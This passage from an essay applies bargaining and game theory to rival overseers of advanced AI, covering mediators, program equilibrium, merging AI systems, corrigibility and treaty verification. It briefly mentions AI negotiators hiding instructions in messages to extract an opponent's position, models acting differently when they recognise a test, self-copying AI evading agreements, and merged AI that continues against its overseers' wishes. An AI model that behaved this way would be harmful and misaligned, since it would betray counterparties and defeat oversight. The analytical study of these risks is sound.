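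Rivals may also fail to reach a bargain because they cannot commit to keeping it. A rising power can promise not to exploit its strength later, but it will have a reason to break the promise once it is strong. A declining power may therefore attack while it still can.

Finally, the prize may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Two princes could toss a coin for the throne, for example, but each would need to trust the other to accept losing.

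The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expects a rival's AI to put it permanently behind is like the declining power in that argument, but with less time to act. AI may also give rivals new ways to make promises binding, but they first have to find terms worth agreeing to.

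### Choosing one deal from many

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among the deals that both sides prefer to no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed.

Suppose one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning Fearon's war. War is then worth $50 to it and $10 to its rival. If the stronger state receives x, the product of the gains is

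(x − 50) × (100 − x − 10).

The product of the two sides' gains is largest at x = 70, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400. A 60–40 split gives only 10 × 30 = 300. The solution is appealing because each side gets roughly what its strength would bring without having to fight. It isn't a moral ideal, since it gives the stronger side more.

Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the rule to larger groups by excluding any division that a coalition could block. This matters to small overseers, because the others can combine against them.

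### What secrets cost

Nash's rule assumes that the sides know what each would get without a deal. Economists have used a simple sale to measure how much the sides can lose when they lack this information. A seller values an object at s and a buyer values it at b. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each person knows only their own. Both would gain from a trade whenever b is larger than s.

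In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied in 1983, a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Both have a reason to misstate what the good is worth to them. A seller who asks for a little more, for example, gets a better price whenever the trade still goes through. Suppose the good is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer, with each value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the best equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

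| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Trade at 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No trade, and a gain of 0.20 lost |

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, report that this equilibrium achieves 84 per cent of the possible gains. It loses only the smaller gains, but in 7 cases out of 32, or about 22 per cent, the buyer and seller can tell from the two prices that both would gain from a trade that the rules forbid. They would then like to reopen the talks, but if they had expected a second round, they would have bluffed more in the first.

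No other procedure does better on average in this example. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved a more general result. Suppose the two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap so that nobody can be sure there is a gain from trade, and both people care only about their average winnings. If either can walk away and no outsider adds money, no procedure produces a trade in every case where both would gain. In the example, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 to make every worthwhile trade happen, which is as much as the trades are worth on average.

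Real bargainers do worse than the theory requires. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, a study of wholesale used-car sales, found that 17 to 24 per cent of negotiating pairs failed to trade when both would have gained, losing 12 to 23 per cent of the available gains. The best procedure possible with private information would have lost very little in that market. AI could therefore help considerably just by bargaining better, even if it couldn't prevent the losses that the theorem makes unavoidable.

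### What an AI mediator could change

People have suggested an AI mediator that hears both sides' secrets, announces a deal and is then deleted. A human mediator can't forget a secret on purpose, so rivals might tell such an AI things they would never tell a person. But forgetting alone doesn't get around the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which already allows for a broker to whom both sides report in confidence. Bargaining can still fail because each side has reason to lie to the broker.

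Verification would remove that difficulty. If the mediator could inspect a state's arsenal or a company's computer records, the owner couldn't exaggerate. Rivals might even volunteer for inspection, because refusing would make them look weak. A state normally has a good reason to refuse, since a rival that learned how the state would break into its networks could repair them. A mediator that erased what it saw would remove that reason, if both sides trusted the people who built and ran it.

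This could be especially useful in disputes that might lead to war. Suppose both sides know that the stronger side has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but neither knows how much the other dreads fighting. Splitting what they are fighting over 70–30 is still better than war for both, because each gets what it could expect to win without suffering the losses of war. Ausubel and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that a particular price suits both sides. A mediator that could establish the odds would therefore not need to find out how determined each side was. The rivals might still hold out for more than 70 or 30, but they would both know of a reasonable settlement.

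An overseer's determination is much harder to verify than its weapons, because it depends on what the overseer wants. An overseer that is still reflecting may not know what it wants, and an honest AI can't report a preference that its overseer hasn't formed. AI also can't stop either side from walking away. A world government could force rivals to accept a settlement, but that would be a different remedy from bargaining.

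Some of the theorem's other assumptions may not fit powerful overseers. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that fully efficient deals are possible if the bargainers are risk-averse enough, as an overseer bargaining over its own survival probably is. The theorem also covers only a single object, while *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) finds that trading two different assets can ease the problem under some conditions, for example when an owner would like to sell one and keep the other. AI negotiators could search thousands of issues for such exchanges, which human diplomats don't have time to do.

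### Agreeing before the winner is known

Better bargaining may come too late. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob begin talking when neither knows which of them will end up with more power. They talk slowly because they would like to settle their disagreements that way, but the competition between them speeds up, and one of them wins before they agree on anything.

Fearon's $100 example and Nash's rule show how the terms change. War still costs each side $20.

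| Alice's chance of winning | Least that Alice will accept | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $50 | $50 |
| 70% | $50 | $70 | $30 |
| 90% | $70 | $90 | $10 |
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $0 |

At the start, both rivals might gladly have promised that the winner would give the loser half, since this would not have lowered either one's share on average. Once Alice is certain to win, only kindness or an earlier promise would lead her to share.

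Alice and Bob could rush to compromise before the result is clear, but a detailed agreement made in a hurry may be far from what they would have chosen with more time. Christiano therefore suggests a minimal agreement that they could reach quickly, leaving the details for later. He offers three versions, which he calls "pretty weird".

Alice and Bob could agree not to look at the results of the competition until they had negotiated a fuller deal. This would be awkward with corrigible AI, which is designed to keep its overseer informed, because each of them would have to order their AI to hide the results. Either could cancel their order at any time. They would also struggle to correct their AI systems' mistakes without seeing what those systems were doing.

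Alternatively, the rivals could promise to let the competition finish and then divide everything according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result. This needs no secrecy, but it does require AI that can predict people very accurately and a winner who keeps the promise even if it means giving up much of what they won.

Christiano's third idea might work even without a promise. After winning, Alice waits until technology is far more advanced and then simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If she does this carefully enough, she can't tell whether she is the real winner or a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to decide how to treat her. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and expects Bob to copy her choice. Keeping everything would get her everything if she is real and nothing if she is simulated. Sharing equally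 would get her half either way, which is better for anyone who dislikes large risks. A winner who didn't believe she could be in a simulation would have no such reason to share.

Existing promises are much vaguer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were compatible, and the promise does not cover what the rival would have to do in return. Still, companies could quickly make short promises of this kind to each other, before any of them has a decisive lead.

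Christiano has no complete solution to the timing problem, though he worries about it less than about manipulation. Overseers who want the fairest terms have to negotiate before they have had much time to reflect, when they know the least about what they want. The best early promise may be one that commits them to very little, such as leaving every party enough resources to take part in later decisions.

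### When one side can destroy the prize

Christiano's list of ways that strategy-stealing can fail includes a minority getting half of everything by threatening to destroy the world. Under Nash's rule, the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have if talks failed. Suppose a majority holds 99 per cent of all resources and a minority holds 1 per cent. The minority gets only its 1 per cent if both sides would keep what they have without a deal. But if the minority would destroy everything, both would be left with nothing, and the product of their gains is largest when they divide the total equally.

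The same arithmetic applies to smaller threats. If Bob acquires a weapon that is useless to him but would do $1,000 of damage to Alice, and both expect him to use it if talks fail, she pays him $500 under the rule. Some people see this as a reason to reject the rule, but a better rule is hard to find because there is no generally accepted way to separate extortion from hard bargaining. Refusing to trade with somebody seems different from threatening to harm them, but the difference depends on what each side was entitled to, and rivals may disagree about that.

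The minority's threat to destroy everything works only if the majority believes it. The minority would lose its own 1 per cent by carrying it out, so a sensible minority would back down if the majority refused its demands. The greatest danger comes from people who don't mind the destruction, or who have found a way to make it automatic. A corrigible AI is a poor tool for making it automatic, because its overseer can always call off the attack. That control makes the AI's threats hard to believe, just as it makes its promises hard to trust.

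A majority could protect itself by establishing early that it never gives in to threats. But if the minority has already committed to carrying out its threat, the refusal leads to disaster. Each side therefore gains by committing first, which creates another race in which taking time to reflect is a disadvantage. Preventing a small group from getting such weapons is safer than having the best policy for responding to its threats, and it also requires everyone else to agree.

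Threats short of total destruction can also change a deal. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) models two sides that take turns making offers and can destroy some of the possible outcomes as they do so. The paper's example is a union that neglects a company's machines during a pay dispute. Each side destroys the outcomes that its opponent likes best. If both have equal power to destroy, they settle where a line from the no-deal point divides the set of possible outcomes into two equal areas. Both can foresee this, so they agree on the first offer, and the side that makes it destroys at most a small part of the set.

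Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, but a law prevents Bob from getting more than 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, since they would have divided it equally without the law and the law still allows an equal split. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, Alice gets 62.5 because the law has already removed the outcomes Bob would have liked best, so she has less left to destroy.

This disagreement between two reasonable theories could cause a conflict. If Alice's AI insists on 62.5 and Bob's insists on 50, their demands add up to 112.5, and there is no deal. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early AGIs could make incompatible demands like these because intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining, and that the consequences could be as serious as a war between great powers. Overseers could reduce the danger by agreeing on a bargaining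 rule before they know which side it favours.

### Larger gains and cheaper deals

Some proposals would use AI to make bargaining more attractive rather than fairer. In a 2019 talk on what he called Paretotopian goal alignment, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could increase the world's resources so much that rivals would have little reason to fight over shares. The name refers to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. His argument depends on extra resources mattering less to those who already have plenty.

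Suppose two equal rivals expect their combined resources to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and each doubling is worth the same to them. A rival that shares equally gains ten doublings, and one that takes everything gains eleven. Even if losing left a rival no poorer than it is today, it would need a 91 per cent chance of victory to make fighting worthwhile. If it instead valued every unit of resources equally, a chance of about 50 per cent would be enough.

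Drexler's case is therefore strong for people who want comfort and security, but much weaker for those who want as much of something as possible. The research organisation Forethought thinks people are reasonably likely to have the second kind of preference when they allocate distant galaxies they will never visit. Rivals also have to believe that the growth is coming and that they will live to enjoy it, which may be difficult during a crisis.

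Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2025 that personal AI agents could bargain on people's behalf over everyday conflicts. He drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people affected by a nuisance could agree on an efficient solution if they had clear rights and bargaining cost nothing. For example, agents could negotiate with an airport about night flights on behalf of ten thousand residents who couldn't each do so themselves. Krier accepts that a state would still have to define the rights and enforce the deals.

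Easier negotiation doesn't stop people from lying about how much the noise bothers them. In ordinary markets, having many traders reduces this problem. Ausubel and colleagues cite a model in which the loss from private information shrinks with the square of the number of traders on each side, so ten times as many traders means roughly a hundredth of the loss. The leading AI overseers would get little of this benefit because they are few and one can't simply replace another as a partner in a treaty.

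Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines how much many owners could gain by funding things they all value. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values filling it with simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as filling it with happy civilisations, but values happy civilisations no matter who creates them. If everyone chooses the civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which leaves them a thousand times better off than if everyone had chosen simulations.

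Each owner would do better still by filling their own galaxy with simulations while the others paid for the civilisations. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would solve this through voluntary contracts, since it could make deals easier to reach and promises credible, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to escape. An owner might even alter their own mind to stop valuing the civilisations, which would leave them no reason to contribute. Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

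The gain disappears when there are few owners. Two overseers with the same preferences would get only twice as much of something they value a thousandth as much as simulations, so both would choose simulations. If a race leaves power with two or three overseers, AI may be able to negotiate peace between them but have little of this larger benefit to offer.

### AI mediators and negotiators so far

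In a study published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a British political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The machine then selected the statement with the best overall support. The group criticized this statement, and the machine used the criticism to revise it.

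The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. This is encouraging evidence that AI can write statements that people with different views will accept. But the participants had nothing to gain by misstating their opinions and didn't have to give anything up, so the experiments didn't test what makes bargaining between rivals hard.

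In a 2025 competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, entrants from around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then played well over 100,000 negotiations against each other. Agents that behaved warmly, for example by asking questions and expressing gratitude, reached more deals. Dominant agents took a larger share of the value in the deals they reached. Some entrants used methods that have no close human equivalent, such as hiding instructions in a message to make the opposing AI reveal its position. An overseer that sends an AI to negotiate therefore exposes it to attacks by the other side, much as a leader who talks to a rival risks being manipulated.

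Anthropic had AI agents trade real goods in Project Deal, which it reported in 2026. Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without asking for further approval. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which its strongest model at the time bargained for some people and a much smaller one bargained for others. People represented by the stronger model got better deals. Those with the weaker model hardly noticed, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made little measurable difference. This was a small trial among colleagues trading household items, and Anthropic was studying its own products, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to anything larger.

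If the pattern held for companies and states, an overseer with a weaker AI would have reason to delay negotiating until it had a better one, while the leader would want to sign immediately. That would make it harder to reach agreements before the winner is known. The two sides could avoid the problem by using the same model, but if one of them had built it, the other would have to make sure the model didn't secretly favour its maker.

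## Agreements enforced by inspecting or merging AI systems

An agreement is of little use if one side can ignore it afterwards. The discussion of a 2019 post by Wei Dai gives an example in which countries A and B both know that A would win a war between them with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten numbers. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war and would save $1 trillion.

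But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway. B's overall probability of falling is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the roll gives B very little protection. B could instead surrender in exchange for compensation, but once A controls B, it can take the compensation back. Fearon identified this commitment problem as one of the causes of war.

A commitment is a promise that the other side can rely on because the promiser can't break it or would lose too much by doing so. Courts enforce many promises within a country, but no court can force a great power to accept the result of a die roll it agreed to and lost. AI might let rivals do without a court, either by inspecting the software that will carry out a promise or by merging their AI systems into one that pursues an agreed compromise.

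### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses for them and can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A program can be written to cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of it, and to defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. The players cooperate without trusting each other or expecting to meet again, because nobody can alter a program after submitting it.

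Promises of this kind are older than computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side's promise depends on the other's. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes that promise, none gains by undercutting the rest, so all can charge what a monopolist would, which benefits the shops at their customers' expense.

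Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. If someone adds a harmless comment to one copy, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Two governments with the same policy would fail to cooperate if their engineers used different programming languages.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a program called FairBot that responds to what its opponent will do rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system is sound.

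Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. They do so because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find that its opponent cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making P true. The system can prove this conditional from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

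A real program can't search through every possible proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that the result still holds for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict what two such programs would do, and all of them were wrong at first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) found similar surprises in a setting where institutions can fully read each other's procedures. Negotiators who open their AI systems to each other should therefore not rely on intuition about what will happen.

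A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but if both programs do this, each runs the other forever. They can avoid the loop by cooperating without running the other's code in, say, 5 per cent of cases. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average, always with a decision to cooperate, which each program in the chain copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this general kind are relatively robust, since they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically.

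### Language models as players

These ideas used to work poorly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code, but the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code than those programs were.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. That accuracy would be enough for the stag hunt described earlier, in which an overseer needed 80 per cent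 confidence to hold back. But the strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write its own programs over ten rounds. The model saw its opponent's previous program before writing each new one. They told some players only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

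The researchers also calculated which type would spread if the more successful types grew more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either honest players or deceivers could form a stable population. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the players who simply maximised their score took over. The programs relied on their opponents' code mostly in the first round, and later responded more to how earlier rounds had gone. Overseers facing a single irreversible choice would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

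Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. One player can share a sum equally or keep all of it, and a language model reads both players' strategies to work out which choice that player's strategy implies. Of the nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping everything came last.

Two of the other strategies had incompatible rules for protecting cooperation. One did not share with anyone who was generous to selfish players, because such generosity rewards selfishness. The other did not share with anyone who would take from a generous player. The two strategies took from each other, although both rules were reasonable and each strategy could read the other's rule.

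In all these games, the organisers made sure that the program or document a player submitted was the one that determined the player's moves. Rival states have no organiser to ensure this, so one state could show the other a cooperative program and then use a different one.

### Merging two AI systems

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AI systems could cooperate by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and handing over everything they own to it. Each would only need to check the new AI during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The two systems could also avoid the difficulties companies face when they cooperate by trading, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or by merging, which creates the lasting problem of getting managers and staff to serve the owners.

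A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. To merge two functions, the builders multiply each by a weight and add the results. Suppose Alice's AI wants forest, Bob's wants farmland, and they have two sites:

| | Units of forest it could hold | Units of farmland it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Site 2 | 3 | 9 |

With equal weights, the merged AI plants forest on the first site and farms the second. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 9, whereas splitting both sites in half would give them 6.5 each. But if Alice's weight is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8, forest on the first site counts for 2 and farmland for 3.2, so the merged AI farms both sites and Alice gets nothing. Merging makes a bargain enforceable, but Alice and Bob still have to bargain over the weights.

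In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, written two months later, Dai noticed that a weighted sum sometimes can't express a deal that both sides would accept. In Dai's example, one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent made into staples. Each counts success as 1 and anything less as 0. They can't both succeed, but both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe equally.

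Suppose a merged AI that weights both goals equally would have an 80 per cent chance of success if it pursued the paperclip goal and a 79 per cent chance if it pursued the staple goal. It would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI, foreseeing this, refuses to merge. Both might agree to an AI that tosses a coin to choose the goal, giving each side about a 40 per cent chance. But by the standard definition, a rational agent maximises its expected utility, which is 0.795 with the coin toss and 0.8 with paperclips. A rational merged AI would therefore skip the coin toss, so the two rational AI systems can agree only to create one that is irrational by that definition.

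Different beliefs can cause the same problem. In Dai's second example, two AI systems find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Trying a combination costs a dollar. Both AIs value the dollar at 2 and the safe's contents at 3. Acting alone, each would try its own combination, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the dollar's 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, for an expected value of 1.35, and would try neither. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge on those terms.

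Dai expected in 2008 that a society of AI systems might merge until only one was left. By 2019 he had extended the idea to AI systems without explicit utility functions, which could jointly build successors with compromise values, somewhat like parents raising children together. He worried that AI systems with simple values would find this easier.

A merger is particularly awkward for overseers who are still reflecting, because they don't yet have final goals to combine. They could agree now on how much weight each overseer's goals will get, and have the merged AI pursue whatever goals each eventually settles on. But each overseer would have to trust the merged AI to protect their reflection from the other side, and checking the formula that combines their goals wouldn't be enough to justify that trust.

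### When the overseer can cancel the promise

Inspection and merger both face the difficulty described earlier, that others can trust a corrigible AI's promises only as far as they trust its overseer. Bob could understand Alice's AI perfectly and learn only that it will do whatever she says. If he is 99 per cent sure he has understood the AI correctly, but only 60 per cent sure she won't change her orders, he can be only about 59 per cent confident in its promise.

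*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the requirement that any successor a corrigible AI builds must also obey shutdown commands. This requirement would apply to an AI created by a merger. If the merged AI obeys a shutdown command from either overseer, either can cancel the bargain, but if it obeys only joint commands, neither can correct it alone. Dai concluded in 2019 that a corrigible AI apparently couldn't merge with one that was not corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way. Overseers who insisted on corrigibility could then lose to groups whose AI systems merged freely.

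Joint control is one way out. Its effect depends on who can stop the AI and who can change its instructions:

| Who can stop it | Who can change it | What happens to the promise | What happens to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either overseer | Either overseer | Either can cancel it | Either can fix a fault |
| Either overseer | Both together | It holds if stopping doesn't pay | Either can halt a fault, but repairs need both |
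| Both together | Both together | It is hard to break | Either can keep a fault going |

The middle arrangement looks best for two overseers who each fear a faulty AI, but much depends on what happens to their resources after one of them stops it. If each gets its resources back, a side that has grown stronger can stop the AI whenever the bargain no longer suits it. If the resources stay frozen until both agree, stopping is less tempting, but the overseer who can survive the freeze longer can use the threat of stopping to win concessions. For example, an overseer with food for a year could win them from one with food for a month.

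*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals to apply a similar idea to hardware. Each state would keep its own corrigible AI, but states would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

A narrower option is an order that the overseer can't take back. Alice might instruct her AI to refuse to help train a larger model for six months, even if she later changes her mind. She could still correct everything else it does. If the order was a mistake, she couldn't reverse it for up to six months, and a lot can go wrong in that time. To convince Bob, she would also have to show that she had no other AI to do the training.

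Time limits reduce the harm from mistakes but also weaken the commitment. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to speed up. He still recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

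Monitoring chips and data centres leaves each AI fully obedient to its overseer but makes it hard for the overseer to break a promise secretly. As long as inspectors only watch, this has little effect on the overseer's ability to correct the AI. An agreed limit on training could still prevent an overseer from retraining a faulty model, so the agreement would need an exception for repairs, which a dishonest overseer could try to abuse. If inspectors can also switch chips off, whoever controls the switches can disable an AI that its overseer badly needs.

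Monitoring seems the most promising of these methods for protecting time to reflect. Alice and Bob can agree not to race for two years even if they don't yet know what they ultimately want, and breaking the agreement would probably require a lot of visible equipment. An agreement to share the distant future would have to outlast any inspectors and perhaps the overseers. Merging might make such an agreement reliable, but it would also be the hardest method to correct.

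### Opaque networks and hidden copies

The theory usually assumes an AI with a readable program or an explicit goal, but today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers called weights. In the 2019 discussion, a critic objected that an AI might behave as if it were maximising a utility function and still encode that function in a form that is very hard to write down.

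Dai replied that AI systems might only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then maximise a weighted average of their outputs. If those parts were too entangled with the rest, he expected AI with separable values to win in the long run because it could merge. Engineers don't know how to isolate a large model's values this way, and a long-run advantage would not help overseers who need to make a deal with the AI they have.

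Inspectors can't yet predict how a model will behave by reading its weights. Bob's inspectors could run Alice's model on thousands of test cases, but they couldn't try every situation, and the model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Giving them the weights would also let them copy the AI. Alice could instead have a short, readable program make one decision, as the players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games did. That would work well for releasing a payment that the program controls, but it would not stop Alice from launching an attack by other means.

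The same critic argued that it might be harder for AI than for people to keep agreements. People have bodies, so the authorities can usually find and punish them, but an AI that breaks an agreement could copy itself to computers all over the world.

This objection is weaker against corrigible AI, because its overseer is a person, company or state with property to lose. Bob doesn't need to find every copy of Alice's AI if he can impose sanctions on Alice. Obedience makes the AI's promises less reliable, but it also makes the overseer responsible if the AI breaks them. Hidden copies also need chips to run on, so inspectors might find them by looking for hardware.

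### What inspectors can check so far

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. They must check that the AI work a state declares follows the rules, and that the state is not hiding any other large-scale work. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips;
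- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. They also warn that inspection could expose secrets or concentrate power, and suggest that any use of the equipment to enforce rules should need approval from several parties.

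*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy when the owner of the computers cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

Chips that count their own calculations would be harder to fool. In one design, the counters would take up less than 1 per cent of the area of Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari cites estimates that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread, or five and a half to eight years in all. He argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors work to.

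Some useful steps are much simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule that AI data centres contain no other computing, and rates it highly feasible within one or two years. Inspectors could then learn more from a building's power use. Keeping AI out of military bases would also make it easier for a state to let inspectors in.

Even under a limit on chips, researchers can find ways to get more out of each one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore lists 28 possible ways to check whether states are obeying limits on research itself. Some research is detectable because scientists need computers to test their ideas and few people can advance the most capable models. The paper predicts that AI will automate much of this work, which would leave fewer people for inspectors to interview.

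Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that enforcement gets harder as dangerous AI requires less computing power. They call the level at which a policy stops working its enforcement breaking point. If a forbidden project needed 10,000 chips today and half as many each year, it would need about 220 after five and a half years and about 40 after eight. On these invented numbers, a violation would no longer require a large data centre by the time meters became widespread. The meters could still count calculations on a small group of chips, but inspectors would have far more owners to watch.

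An agreement that only has to hold for a few years therefore has a much better chance than one that must hold for decades. It could rely at first on whistleblowers, intelligence and power readings while engineers developed better tools. States would still have to agree on which technical limits reduce the danger, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

### Commitments that nobody can undo

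*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments has both good and bad uses. It could make an AI mediator easier to trust with secrets, but it could also help with extortion. If an AI is certain to carry out a threat, its owner can't call the threat off after discovering a mistake.

Program equilibrium has the same weakness. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Alice could commit to a program that defects 49 per cent of the time if Bob's program always cooperates, and defects every time otherwise. If Bob gives in, Alice gets 2.49 on average and he gets 1.02, although equal cooperation would have given them 2 each. He still has reason to give in, because he gets at most 1 if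 he refuses. Alice gets this advantage by committing first, so players may race to commit here too, as they can with threats.

Agreements can also bind people who had no part in them. European powers competed fiercely in the nineteenth century, but they divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. Overseers with powerful AI might reach a stable agreement at the expense of everyone without such AI.

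Parties to an ordinary treaty can usually get out of it. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A merged AI with a fixed goal might continue even if every party wanted it to stop. Its builders could avoid this by letting the overseers change it if they all agree. The agreement would still protect just as well against a single cheat, but this would not help later generations if the overseers refused to change anything.

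Christiano admits that his wish to restrict some binding commitments is paternalistic. He thinks totalitarian governments account for only a small part of the danger of lock-in, though people often discuss the two together. He isn't sure that a global democracy would do better. A majority of voters could, for example, order an AI to preserve their religion or constitution forever.

He doesn't say exactly which commitments he would restrict. A reasonable rule might allow temporary promises not to attack or race but forbid orders that permanently fix an AI's values or the division of power. This would preserve agreements that give people time to reflect while preventing those that could make reflection pointless.

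Such a ban would be very hard to enforce, though. Chip meters and power sensors could help reveal a large training run, but they would not reveal that an overseer had told an existing AI never to accept new values. Overseers might also hurry to give such orders before the ban began, as with an expected freeze on AI development.

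## Whether alignment research must be paired with work on coordination and wisdom

Somebody has to develop the treaties, inspection tools and bargaining methods that would give overseers time to reflect. Researchers disagree about how much of this work people should do before anyone knows how to build reliably aligned AI. Some want to solve alignment first and use the resulting AI to help with everything else. Others expect that help to come too late, or expect each overseer to use it against rival overseers.

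### One problem among several

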